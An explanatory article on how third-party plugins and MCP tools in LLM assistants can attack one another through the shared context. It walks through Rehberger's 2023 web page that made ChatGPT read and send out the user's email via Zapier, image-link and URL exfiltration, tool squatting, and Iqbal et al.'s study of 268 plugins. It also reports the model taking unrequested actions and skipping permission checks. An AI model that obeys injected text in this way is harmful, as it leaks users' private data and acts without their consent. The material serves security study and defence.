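# Attacks between third-party plugins, apps and tools in LLM assistants

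## How assistants put many developers' tools into one context

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor is an application built around a large language model. The model by itself only produces text, so it cannot look up a forecast or search a mailbox. Assistant makers therefore let outside companies and individual programmers supply *tools*, which are functions the model can call. A third-party tool comes from a developer who is neither the user nor the assistant's maker. It often runs on the developer's own server, where neither the user nor the assistant's maker can see it run.

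Over the years, these tools have been called plugins, Actions, connectors, apps and MCP servers, but they have usually worked in much the same way. The assistant combines each developer's tool descriptions, the user's words and whatever the tools return into a single body of text, the *shared context*, and gives it to the model. Text from one developer can therefore affect what the model does with another developer's tool as well as their own.

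### One request, step by step

Suppose an assistant has two third-party tools, one from a mail company that searches and sends email, and one from a hobbyist that fetches weather forecasts. The user wants to know whether it will rain at a picnic her friend Anna emailed her about.

| Step | What joins the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The conversation opens | Standing instructions for the model | The assistant's maker |
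| | "Mail: search the user's mailbox, or send a message" | The mail company |
| | "Weather: get the forecast for a place and a day" | The weather developer |
| 2. The user asks | Her question about rain at Anna's picnic | The user |
| 3. The model picks a tool | A request to search mail for "Anna picnic" | The model |
| 4. The mail service answers | "Saturday noon, by the boathouse in Henley. Bring a blanket." | Anna |
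| 5. The model picks again | A request for the forecast, with place "Henley" and day "Saturday" | The model |
| 6. The weather service answers | "Henley, Saturday: dry until 3 pm, then showers" | The weather developer |
| 7. The model replies | An answer that draws on both results | The model |

The text in each row stays in the context, so when the model writes its reply in step 7, its input includes all the rows above, with text from five authors besides the model itself.

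In the ChatGPT plugins of 2023, the *tool descriptions* in step 1 reached the model through two files. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) uses the travel site Kayak as an example. Kayak's *manifest* gave the plugin's name, its sign-in method, a link to legal terms and two descriptions, one for humans and one for the model. Its *API specification* (an API is the interface through which one program makes requests of another) listed the addresses that ChatGPT could call, with a line of plain English on each address and each piece of data to send. The entry for a flight's origin told the model that Kayak would approximate the origin if the request left it out. Kayak's two descriptions were the same sentence, but the file format let a developer tell the user and the model different things. According to OpenAI's announcement of the feature, *ChatGPT plugins*, ChatGPT placed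 the documentation of every enabled plugin in the conversation context, so all of them ran in one conversation.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, replaces the files with messages. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools through this protocol. The assistant requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and input schema. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also uses a weather tool, `get_weather`, as its example. The tool's one input is a city name or zip code.

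What the assistant then does with the list is its maker's decision. Commonly it pastes the list into the model's instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, write the model's input as

LLM(*p* ⊕ *T*, *q*, *O*)

where *p* is the system prompt (the standing instructions of step 1), *T* the list of tool names and descriptions, *q* the user's request and *O* the observations so far, tool results included. The sign ⊕ stands for joining two strings end to end. Adding a set of malicious tools *T*ᵐ turns the first term into *p* ⊕ *T* ⊕ *T*ᵐ. On this model, the attacker's text lands in the same block as the assistant maker's own instructions, and it is there for every request, before any tool has run.

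The model then uses the tools' names and descriptions to choose one, and writes out its name and arguments. The assistant, which is ordinary software, sends these to the server. The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that the assistant show the inputs before sending them. Both are worded as "should", so an assistant can skip them and still conform to the specification.

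The server returns a *tool result*, which the assistant adds to the context before running the model again. Developers can declare a format for results. In the specification's weather example, the format requires temperature and humidity to be numbers, but the third field, conditions, accepts any string, including text unrelated to the weather.

In step 5, a detail from a private email went to a hobbyist's server, as the user wanted. Putting tools in one context is useful because the model can carry data from one to the next, and MCP's maintainers recently made the protocol rely on this more. Since July 2026 the protocol has kept no session between calls, so a server that needs to remember a shopping basket returns an identifier as text, and the model passes it back with the next call. The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes it as an advantage that "the model can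 see the handle and thread it between tools". Completely isolating the tools from each other would stop the attacks, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering the picnic question.

### Prompt injection, OAuth and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection* is text that someone other than the user or the platform places in the model's input and that the model follows as an instruction. It works because a model has no separate channel for instructions, so Anna's email and the user's question are both English sentences in the same input. Assistants mark where each part came from, and their makers train models to give less weight to what tools return, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. OpenAI knew of the problem when it announced plugins, because its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and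 send fraudulent email.

*OAuth* is a standard for giving a program access to someone's account without giving it the password. To connect a mailbox, the user signs in with the mail company and approves a list of permissions. The mail company then issues a token, a secret string that the program attaches to its later requests. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes the same basic steps for services that need an individual sign-in. A separate setting controls when ChatGPT stops to ask the user, with options up to "Allow all actions" for some apps, but it doesn't change the underlying access. The token determines whose mailbox the assistant may open and what it may do there, but doesn't show which sentence in the context prompted a request.

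That gap can make the assistant a *confused deputy*, an old computer security term for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. In the textbook case, a compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that folder told the compiler to save his debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. An assistant with a mail token is in the compiler's position whenever a stranger's text can make it run a search or send a message.

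### Two ways in

An attacker's text can enter the shared context through a tool description or a tool result. The route determines who can carry out the attack and whether the malicious tool has to run.

A tool's description comes from its developer, or from someone who has taken over the developer's server. The tool's name and the notes on its inputs are grouped with the description here, since the assistant loads them all together. Zhang and colleagues count inputs as a separate entry point because that attack succeeds only when the model fills them in. In the arrangement above, a description is loaded before the first call and stays for the whole conversation, so it can influence the model even if the tool never runs. For example, a weather tool's description is still in the context while the model handles the user's mail, even if she never asks about the weather. MCP servers that change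 how other servers' tools are used depend on this. A reviewer can read a description before anyone installs the tool, which makes the attack easier to spot, but MCP allows a server to change its list of tools later.

A tool's result enters the context only after the tool is called, but far more people can write text that ends up in it. Anna is not a developer, and the user installed nothing of hers, but she put a sentence into the context by sending an email. The mail tool can deliver an attack even if it is not malicious, and a review of its code and description would not catch the attack because the text does not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues distinguish results that a malicious server composes from what they call retrieval injection, where a tool fetches data that an attacker has poisoned.

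### What one tool can do to another

Suppose now that the weather developer is the attacker and the mail tool the target.

The attacker can **read the mail tool's data**. He adds an input for background information to his own tool, and the model fills it with what it has just found in the mailbox. The mail tool works correctly, and the leak happens in the call to the weather server, so this variant needs the malicious tool to run. Zhang and colleagues call the general form an out-of-scope parameter. OpenAI's *Plugins*, the current rules for developers, forbids tools from asking for the full conversation history or for broad context "just in case".

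The attacker can **hijack the mail tool's calls**. His text makes the model send a message the user did not ask for, or change the recipient of one she did. Either route into the context works. The mail company's server receives a well-formed request with a valid token and cannot distinguish it from one the user intended. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the assistant as the deputy.

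The attacker can also **impersonate** the mail company's tool, so that the model sends him requests meant for the company. Copying or claiming another tool's name, function or topic for this purpose is usually called *squatting*. MCP by itself offers little protection, because it treats tool names as unique only within a single server. Two servers may both offer a tool named `search`. The specification recommends that assistants add a prefix to tell such tools apart, but warns against using the server's own name, which may not be unique either. Zhang and colleagues build two squatting attacks from tool definitions. One uses a near-copy of a trusted tool's name, and the other adds a boast to a copied description. They also build a related attack from tool results, in which a tool reports that it has been replaced and directs the model to a second, harmful tool.

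One of these effects can lead to another. A fake mail search tool captures every query it receives, and its invented results can then influence how the assistant uses the real mail tool.

### Plugins, Actions, MCP and plugins again

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, with Expedia, Kayak, Slack and Zapier among the first partners. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison presented a plugin he had built in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023). Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation.

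OpenAI began phasing out plugins in November 2023. That month it introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, which could reach outside services through *Actions*. Actions had a structure similar to that of plugins, as Iqbal and colleagues note. On 6 November, the day of its developer conference, the company removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins*. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing plugin conversations ended on 9 April, according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

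MCP followed in November 2024; Glama's *MCP Specification 2025-11-25* (2025) gives 25 November 2025 as its first anniversary. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code all follow the same client specification. A developer or an attacker can therefore write one server that works with all of them.

OpenAI also adopted the protocol, though the names it used changed over time. It had been offering *connectors*, which link ChatGPT to a user's account or data in another service. According to Drio's *What Are ChatGPT Apps?*, it introduced apps on 6 October 2025 and renamed the connectors apps on 17 December. The same day, it began accepting submissions from outside developers, as OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) records. On 9 July 2026, it merged the app directory with the plugins of Codex, its coding agent, and called the result Plugins,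 according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*.

A plugin in 2026 therefore differs from one in 2023. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* defines a plugin as a bundle that can hold connected apps and skills (written instructions for the model). OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs in favour of plugins, and its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date. Claude's connectors directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

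Two features of the current ChatGPT create more opportunities for attacks between tools. In 2023, users picked their plugins for each conversation, but ChatGPT now automatically uses any installed plugin when it seems relevant. Eligible users can also set up tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). An outsider who sends an email that matches the trigger can therefore start the model and supply some of the text it reads, although the task pauses if an action needs approval.

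## A web page that made ChatGPT read the user's email, 2023

Less than two months after OpenAI announced plugins, a web page made ChatGPT call a plugin that the user, Johann Rehberger, had not asked for. Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, had enabled WebPilot, which fetches web pages, and Expedia, which searches for flights. The page contained a request for a flight search, and ChatGPT passed it to Expedia without further input from him. Rehberger says in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* that this was when he first realised one plugin's response could trigger another plugin.

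Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* repeated the test. The reporter copied one of the site's own articles, added a request at the end for flights from Seattle to Hawaii, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the copy. ChatGPT summarised it correctly, but then treated the added request as the reporter's own. It told the reporter "You mentioned that you want" a flight and used Expedia to find three, with booking links.

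The attacker is whoever writes the page's text. This may not be the site's owner, since a comment under an article can hold the same request. WebPilot has to run because the text arrives as a tool result, but neither WebPilot nor Expedia is malicious. The harm was small because Expedia only searched, and the user would still have had to click to book. Rehberger pointed out that a plugin for buying groceries might have made a purchase.

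### From the page to the mailbox

Rehberger then looked for a plugin with more power over the user's accounts and found the one for Zapier, a service that links other applications. Once the user had approved access through OAuth, the plugin let ChatGPT reach mail, Google Drive and Slack. On 19 May 2023 he posted a screenshot of a web page stealing email through the plugin. In a post that Thacker (2023) reproduces, he withheld the attack text and asked OpenAI why there was no human in the loop. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of an injection stealing private data through ChatGPT's plugins.

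| Step | What happened | Authority used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker put instructions on a web page | The attacker's own ability to write there |
| 2 | The user asked ChatGPT to read the page, and ChatGPT called WebPilot | The user's request; a public page needs no sign-in |
| 3 | WebPilot returned the page's text, and the model followed the instructions in it | None; the text only had to be in the context |
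| 4 | ChatGPT called Zapier and fetched the latest email | The access to the mailbox that the user had granted |
| 5 | The model summarised the email in 20 words and added the summary to the end of an address on the attacker's server | None; the model was only writing text |
| 6 | ChatGPT called WebPilot again to open that address | WebPilot's ability to open any public page |

The attacker's server received the summary in step 6, as extra characters in the web address that WebPilot requested. Only step 4 needed the user's permission, which she had given. That permission covered reading the mail and didn't limit what the model did with it afterwards.

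Rehberger published the attack text after Zapier had made its fix. It was a few plain sentences instructing ChatGPT to leave the page's content out of its reply, print one line showing that the injection had worked, and then carry out the steps above. It also instructed ChatGPT not to ask for permission, because ChatGPT sometimes stopped to check with the user. Those checks were part of the model's behavior, so injected text that could steer the model could also make it skip them.

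The demonstration took a short summary of one message, but the same steps could have taken a sensitive message or a longer summary. Thacker considers email the worst thing to lose this way because someone who can read it can often take over the victim's other accounts. Rehberger did not say how often the attack worked. Tom's Hardware wrote that ChatGPT might follow an injected instruction "half the time or less", but that was an impression from a handful of tries.

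### Forged requests on the web and between plugins

Rehberger named the attack *cross-plugin request forgery*, after cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an older attack on web browsers. When someone signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie that identifies them. For most of the web's history, browsers attached that cookie to every later request to the site, even if another site's page had caused the request. A hostile page could therefore make a visitor's browser send their bank an order to transfer money, with a valid cookie attached. Rehberger's example is a page that makes the browser send a command to the visitor's home router to change its firewall settings.

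In the plugin version, ChatGPT replaces the browser, the OAuth token replaces the cookie, and Zapier replaces the bank. Both versions are confused deputy attacks.

CSRF is mainly a danger to operations that change something, because a browser normally stops one site from reading another site's responses. The hostile page can send the bank an order but can't see the account balance that comes back. With plugins, read operations are exposed as well, as Rehberger stresses in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Zapier's response goes into the same context as the attacker's instructions, and the model can send it out through another tool, which is how the attack stole the email without changing anything in the mailbox.

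This difference also weakens the usual defence. Many sites put a secret random value in their forms and reject any request without it. This works because a hostile page can't read the form. If a plugin sent such a secret to ChatGPT, the model could read it and include it in the forged request.

### Data that leaves in a web address or an image link

OpenAI had limited its own browsing plugin to GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, partly to rule out submitting forms. It said at launch that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. Step 6 of the email theft is an example of the remaining risk, because the request only fetched a page but its address carried a message to the attacker.

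An attacker could also carry out the last step without WebPilot. ChatGPT writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation that can include images, and the application loaded any linked image from the address given. An attacker could inject text instructing the model to write an image link whose address ended in a summary of the conversation. The image could be a single pixel, which the user would be unlikely to notice, and it loaded without a click. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins: Data Exfiltration via Images & Cross Plugin Request Forgery* describes a test in which the address leaked a secret phrase he had typed earlier in the chat.

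Roman Samoilenko had found this leak at the end of March 2023, a few days before Rehberger found it independently. In Samoilenko's version, as Willison (2023) explains in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, a script on the attacker's site added instructions to any text the visitor copied, and the visitor then had to paste that text into ChatGPT. With a plugin that read web pages, the user didn't need to paste anything for the instructions to reach ChatGPT.

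Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. In the correspondence that followed, he pointed out that plugins would let attackers exploit the leak remotely, but OpenAI told him that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no changes. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness. According to Rehberger's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it that May with a Content-Security-Policy header, which tells the browser which servers it may load content from. Anthropic and Google also fixed data-exfiltration flaws in their products in 2023, judging by the posts that *Trust No AI* (2024) cites.

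OpenAI may have been relying on the model to refuse. When Tom's Hardware tried the image leak, ChatGPT declined, saying that adding such an image to each reply was unsafe. But one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse again. Rehberger's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* includes a server log that shows the leak working on 16 September, when the image's address contained a link to a video made through a ChatGPT plugin. His *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the leak worked again at a live demonstration in December, the day before he noticed that OpenAI had started to block it.

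Rehberger called the December fix imperfect but a step in the right direction. Willison called it "half-baked". The iPhone app did not have it yet, and he expected attackers could get past the filter by hiding data in a subdomain or a file name. Six months later, *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) still described the image leak as only partly mitigated.

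Attackers also found ways to leak data without having the model write a URL. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes an attack from early 2026 in which an email contains instructions and a list of prewritten URLs. None of the URLs contains the user's data, but if each one stands for a letter, the order in which ChatGPT opens them can spell out the data.

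OpenAI now treats this as a distinct class of attack. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that a web address can carry data as well as a destination. OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, is meant to detect when information the assistant learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI says the assistant then either shows the user what it would send and asks her to confirm, or blocks the request and tells the model to find another way. Safe Url acts at step 6 and doesn't depend on the model having recognised the injection in step 3.

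### Zapier's confirmation

Zapier made the first fix for the email theft in 2023. It addressed step 4 by requiring the user to give confirmation while signed in to Zapier. *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, by the plugin developer Saif, describes this as going to Zapier's website and approving each request there.

Rehberger praised Zapier for acting promptly and explained why the sign-in mattered. It requires approval from someone who can prove to Zapier that they own the account, which the model cannot do from inside the conversation. If Zapier had instead returned a link to the chat and treated a visit to it as approval, the attacker's text could have told ChatGPT to open the link. If Zapier had asked for approval in the chat, the model could have answered the question itself.

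The user still has to read what she is approving. In the email case, she has a fair chance of noticing the attack, since she asked for a summary of a web page and the Zapier request involves her mailbox. An attack is harder to notice if she did ask for something involving her email and the attacker's request appears among several of her own.

Saif was asking about Email by Nylas, a plugin that also gave access to mail. He felt that the inconvenience of visiting another website for each request made the product worse, and he asked whether other developers had found a middle ground. Nobody in the thread had, and one reply said that any easy, known solution would already be in use.

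Zapier's fix also protected only Zapier. WebPilot still returned whatever a page contained, and each developer of a powerful plugin had to know about the problem and solve it separately. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to fix the problem in ChatGPT. He proposed that plugins should be unable to invoke other plugins by default, and that users should see which plugin ChatGPT was about to call and with what data, perhaps with a chance to edit the data first. With that default, ChatGPT would have to ask the user between the mail search and the weather forecast in the picnic example. One such interruption seems tolerable, but they would add up over a day's work.

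He also pointed to Willison's idea of splitting the work between two models. One model reads untrusted text but can't call tools, and the other calls tools but never reads the untrusted text. This would address the cause more directly, but it would mean giving up the single shared context that plugins were built on.

### OpenAI's rule and the Chat with Code plugin

OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 13 June 2023 in *Function Calling and Other API Updates*, a post about letting other developers' applications call tools. OpenAI wrote that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how untrusted data from a tool's output "can instruct the model to perform unintended actions". The company called this an open research question and said it was working on mitigations. In the meantime, it advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm actions with real-world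 effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

The first half of that advice would not have helped against Rehberger's page. WebPilot came from OpenAI's own store and worked as intended, but the page it fetched was untrustworthy.

The second half became a condition for the plugin store, and OpenAI would reject plugins that did not require the user's confirmation before taking an action. A member of OpenAI's developer forum listed the rule in a reply to Dariel in the thread *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, and gave Zapier as the example to follow. The list also included a requirement that plugins that take real-world actions use OAuth. Rehberger welcomed the confirmation rule and felt "slightly responsible" for it, but doubted that anyone was enforcing it.

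To find out, he downloaded the data on all 445 approved plugins and picked out the 51 that used OAuth. He reasoned that a plugin with an OAuth sign-in probably acts on the user's behalf and may reach personal data. Over several weeks he tried a few of them and found more that were open to forged requests, some of which exposed personal data or let an attacker run code on remote machines. Rehberger does not say in *Plugin Vulnerabilities* how many he tried or how many failed, so we can't tell how many of the 51 were vulnerable. Iqbal and colleagues' study of 268 plugins was more systematic.

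His main example was Chat with Code, a plugin for working with GitHub, which hosts public and private code repositories. Most plugins offered a fixed list of operations. According to its author's description, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, Chat with Code instead had a single general entry point and let ChatGPT choose a function from GitHub's programming library. Signing in was optional, but it gave the plugin access to the user's private repositories. An attacker who could steer the model could then do many different things with them.

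Rehberger's page, opened with WebPilot, made ChatGPT switch all of his private repositories to public. Anyone can read a public repository on GitHub, so the attack needed no image link or specially built address to get the data out. He also put up a milder page for others to try, which made ChatGPT create a new repository and add an issue (a note for a project's developers) to each private one. He suspected that the attack might also work without WebPilot if Chat with Code itself fetched text that an outsider had written, but he had not yet tested that.

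An apparent accident led OpenAI to remove the plugin. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue on its own during a conversation with Chat with Code and another plugin, Link Reader, enabled. Nothing in the user's report suggests an attacker was involved. Chat with Code's description for the model included creating an issue as an example command, so the model may just have generated that command as a natural next step. The story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking the confirmation rule.

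The plugin allowed both the accident and the attack by carrying out any request the model sent. The author added a note saying that OpenAI had removed the plugin for being "too autonomous" and that he planned to require confirmation "before posting / deleting any resources". Taken literally, that would still let a web page read private code without confirmation, a risk that the comparison with CSRF makes easy to overlook. The store's rule was similarly ambiguous, because it applied to "taking an action" and it is unclear whether fetching an email counts as one. Zapier's version was stricter if, as Saif wrote, it required confirmation for each request.

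Rehberger was glad about the removal but pointed out that other plugins remained vulnerable. He had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times in the previous months, "with little to no success or feedback". He had also been writing to plugin developers directly, but some never answered, and some of their listed contact pages no longer existed. He thought this approach could not keep up with the store's growth.

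OpenAI made the attacks harder over the following year. When Rehberger returned to the subject in 2024, ChatGPT had its own browsing tool and his older demonstrations no longer worked. Other researchers told him the same about theirs. But he got a web page to call ChatGPT's tools again, using what *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* calls "minor prompting tricks".

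## A security study of 268 ChatGPT plugins

In Rehberger's demonstrations, the attacker was an outsider who wrote a web page, and the plugins only did what their developers had built them to do. That same summer, Iqbal and two other academics listed what a plugin from a hostile or careless developer could do to users, to ChatGPT and to other plugins, then checked which of these things plugins in OpenAI's store could already do. They published the results in September 2023, while users could still install plugins.

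### From a list of attacks to a count of plugins

The researchers began with attacks that others had found on the web, on phones and in internet-connected devices, which also run third-party software. They kept the ones that a plugin, a user or the platform could carry out in ChatGPT. To find new ones, they used attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and work back through the ways to reach it. They did not assume that any of the parties could trust another, and they allowed for an outsider taking over any of them. They met several times over two months to revise the list.

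The study's final taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by who is attacking whom. Some methods appear more than once. For example, an attacker can copy another plugin's name to steal a user's login details or that plugin's requests.

The researchers studied the plugin store as it stood on 6 June 2023. They downloaded the manifests of all its plugins and wrote a program to request each API specification from the developer's server. This gave them 268 plugins, and they added a few from later dates. They went through the files by hand, noting what each plugin did, whether it needed a link to an account and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks on their list, they installed it in ChatGPT and tested the relevant function. A test could add a new attack to the list or rule out a suspected one. The work ended on 31 July. By 1 August the store had 799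 plugins, nearly three times as many as at the start.

Four of Iqbal and colleagues' counts bear on attacks between plugins:

| What the plugin could do | Number of plugins |
|---|---|
| Hijack requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Hijack all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Influence the requests sent to another plugin | 2 |
| Hijack the user's ChatGPT session | 6 |

The most common risks in the study were direct harms to users. Thirty-seven plugins could manipulate users, 35 could harvest their data and 27 could hijack their accounts on other services.

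These are counts of plugins that showed a risky capability. Iqbal and colleagues did not mount any attacks or establish that any developer was malicious. In a later summary of the study, they emphasise that plugins "could" do these things and say they never assessed whether any did. A risky capability might result from a bug, a badly written description or the lack of a safer way to build the plugin.

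The 12 and the 14 are better read as counts of plugins whose text or behaviour, in the researchers' judgement, already worked somewhat like an attack than as counts of plugins able to attack. Developers kept the descriptions on their own servers, so the developer of any of the 268 plugins could have rewritten its description to give ChatGPT new instructions. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but it could do so only if it noticed the change. A malicious developer might well have kept a harmless description until after the review and never appeared in the counts.

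The researchers did not test OpenAI's review process either. They considered submitting a risky plugin of their own, but decided that the chance of accidentally harming a user outweighed what they would learn. They also thought they already knew enough about the process, because they had seen a public post about having to "personally test 100's of chatgpt plugins" and inferred that a single reviewer was checking them all.

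### Squatting by name, function and topic

On 7 June the store listed two plugins called Upskillr. They had the same name, manifest and API specification, but one came from upskillr.ai and the other from bestviewsreviews.com. The one from bestviewsreviews.com looked like the copy, because what the plugin offered matched the business of upskillr.ai. Its server didn't respond when Iqbal and colleagues tried it, and they could not verify whether anyone behind it had bad intentions. They found one more such pair, both called Scraper.

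This is name squatting. A user who installed the wrong Upskillr would have sent it whatever she meant for the right one, including a password if it asked her to sign in. The attack depends little on the language model, because the user makes the mistake in the store, before the conversation starts. A squatter can also claim the name of an online service that has no plugin yet, so the store has no original to compare it with.

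Squatting by function does depend on the model. Lexi Shopper recommended products from Amazon.com and had the word "Amazon" in its description. In a trial on 9 June, the user asked about shopping on Amazon and told ChatGPT not to use any third-party service, but it called Lexi Shopper anyway. The researchers attributed this to the word "Amazon", which is plausible, but they don't report trying the same request with the word removed from the description.

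Tira was the plugin of the beauty shop tirabeauty.com. Jio, a rival plugin from jiocommerce.io, let users buy from several online shops, including Tira's. When a user with both plugins enabled said she wanted to shop from Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio. Jio may have been entitled to sell Tira's goods, since a service of this kind presumably has some arrangement with the shops it covers. Even so, what the user typed went to a company she had not chosen for that purchase.

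Expedia is the example of squatting by topic. Its developers wrote in the plugin's description that ChatGPT should always use Expedia for any user's travel questions, with "always" and "any" in capitals. To test this, the researchers enabled Expedia alongside the travel plugins Trip.com and Klook and asked travel questions. ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

The trial shows that Expedia got the requests, but it is weaker evidence that the capitalized instruction was the reason. Expedia is a famous company, and ChatGPT might have chosen it over the other two even with a modest description. A second trial without the instruction would have helped to settle this, but the study doesn't report one. It also doesn't report how often ChatGPT chose Expedia, so there is no attack success rate to compare with later experiments.

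A developer can also claim a topic by leaving details out of a plugin's description. Tira's description for human readers mentioned that the shop sold beauty products, but its description for the model mentioned only searching for products in Tira's marketplace, so ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries. In another trial, a user who wanted shoes had enabled both Tira and a second shopping plugin, Uniket. ChatGPT called both and presented the same products for each, but the products it linked to on Tira were unavailable. The researchers think ChatGPT probably made up Tira's results, though they could not rule out a fault at Tira's end. Tira received requests it could not serve on some days, and on another it lost requests meant for it. There is no sign that anyone intended either outcome.

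All the squatting attacks use the plugin's name or description, but the developer receives the user's data only if the plugin runs. A plugin that has been called once could also capture later requests by adding to its result an instruction to send it all questions on some subject.

The two plugins that could influence requests to another plugin allow a different kind of attack, in which ChatGPT still calls the victim plugin. When a job needs several plugins, ChatGPT may copy part of one plugin's result into its request to the next, so the first plugin could alter the data that the second receives. It could also get ChatGPT to call the second plugin repeatedly until its server failed. The study describes this kind of attack without working through an example. Later attacks exploited the same passing of data between tools, using tools described as preparing another tool's input.

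Plugins could also cooperate at the user's expense. For example, a flight plugin might present flights as the best options because a partner's hotel has empty rooms on those dates. The researchers include this in the taxonomy but give no count for it, perhaps because such a deal between two companies need not appear in their plugins' manifests.

### An unused plugin that changed ChatGPT's replies

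AMZPRO helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon. In the plugin's text for the model, its developer instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English, which may have made sense for the listings. But in a trial on 27 July, ChatGPT kept replying in English for the rest of the session, even though the user wrote in another language and had enabled AMZPRO without ever using it.

This is the best-supported example in the study, because Iqbal and colleagues also link to a conversation without AMZPRO, in which ChatGPT replied in the language of the question. The example shows that a plugin's description could change how ChatGPT behaved throughout a conversation, without the plugin running. They call this session hijacking, and the table lists the six plugins they judged capable of it.

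The harm here was an answer in the wrong language. The researchers warn that a malicious developer could use the same method to collect sensitive data, mislead users or send their conversation history elsewhere, but they did not test this. ChatGPT might have refused to send conversations to a stranger, even though it routinely follows users' instructions about which language to reply in. AMZPRO therefore shows that a plugin's description can affect the whole session, but not how much harm it could do there.

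Some plugin developers also put instructions for ChatGPT in their plugins' results, although OpenAI prohibited this. A plugin called AI Agents returned a field named "instructions", which explained how to interpret the rest of the result. When the researchers used AutoInfra1, a plugin that managed users' servers, before setting it up, it returned a paragraph directing ChatGPT to give the user a command that would let the plugin's developer log in to the user's server, and then to call another of the plugin's functions with the server's address.

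A user of AutoInfra1 presumably wanted it to have that access, so this was a setup guide, though an alarming one. But it has the same form as an injected attack. A filter that removed every instruction from plugin results would have blocked the instructions on Rehberger's web page, but it would also have broken AutoInfra1 and probably other legitimate plugins.

### What PDF Exporter received

PDF Exporter turned a ChatGPT conversation into a PDF. To test it, the researchers first asked ChatGPT to log in to a remote server, apparently through another plugin, ChatSSHPlug, which asked users for their password or private key. They typed in a username, password and server address, but the login failed. They then asked for a PDF of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent PDF Exporter the whole exchange, including the password. Iqbal and colleagues reproduce the request in full.

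PDF Exporter had to run to receive the password, but it needed no malicious instruction. It took the text of the conversation as its input, as the user had asked. The user might not have thought about the password several messages earlier, and ChatGPT didn't remind her or remove it. PDF Exporter's privacy policy included a promise not to collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers found nothing in the plugin's specification that would limit the data it received.

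Reflect Notes, a plugin for saving and reflecting on conversations, claimed to encrypt users' data end to end. The researchers found no encryption step in its specification, and in their test the conversation was sent in readable form. Some plugins of this type also required users to sign in. OpenAI had tried to make users hard to track by giving plugins an identifier that lasted no longer than a day or a single chat, but signing in linked the conversations to an email address.

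The Magic plugin shows that a careful developer could not fully prevent this. Its developer wrote in the description that ChatGPT did not need to ask for a user's name or email address. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked it to arrange a trip. ChatGPT included these details in its request to Magic. This did not strictly violate the instruction, which covered asking for details but not what to do with those already in the shared context.

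### Where marketing ends and attack begins

Every plugin developer had to write a description telling ChatGPT when to use the plugin. The description was also partly an advertisement, because ChatGPT used it to choose between competing plugins and might never call one that was described too modestly.

Most software avoids this problem because a program calls a function by its exact name and a browser opens the site at the address in the link. People do register lookalike web addresses, which are hard to police, but someone can at least compare the letters. ChatGPT matched requests to descriptions by meaning. Two descriptions can fit the same requests without sharing a sentence, and it's hard to tell which is impersonating the other. Iqbal and colleagues call the interpretation of natural language one of the fundamental challenges in securing these platforms, because the model can read a description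 too broadly or too narrowly.

OpenAI prohibited the words "plugin", "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" in a plugin's name or description, and it required correct grammar. A text search could have enforced the ban on words, yet the education company edX had a plugin in the store whose description contained two of them. The description of another plugin, SEO, misspelled "this" and "occurrence". A rule against claiming too much would have been far harder to apply, because a reviewer would have had to decide how much was too much. For example, Expedia can help with most travel questions, and Lexi Shopper could hardly have been described accurately without the word "Amazon".

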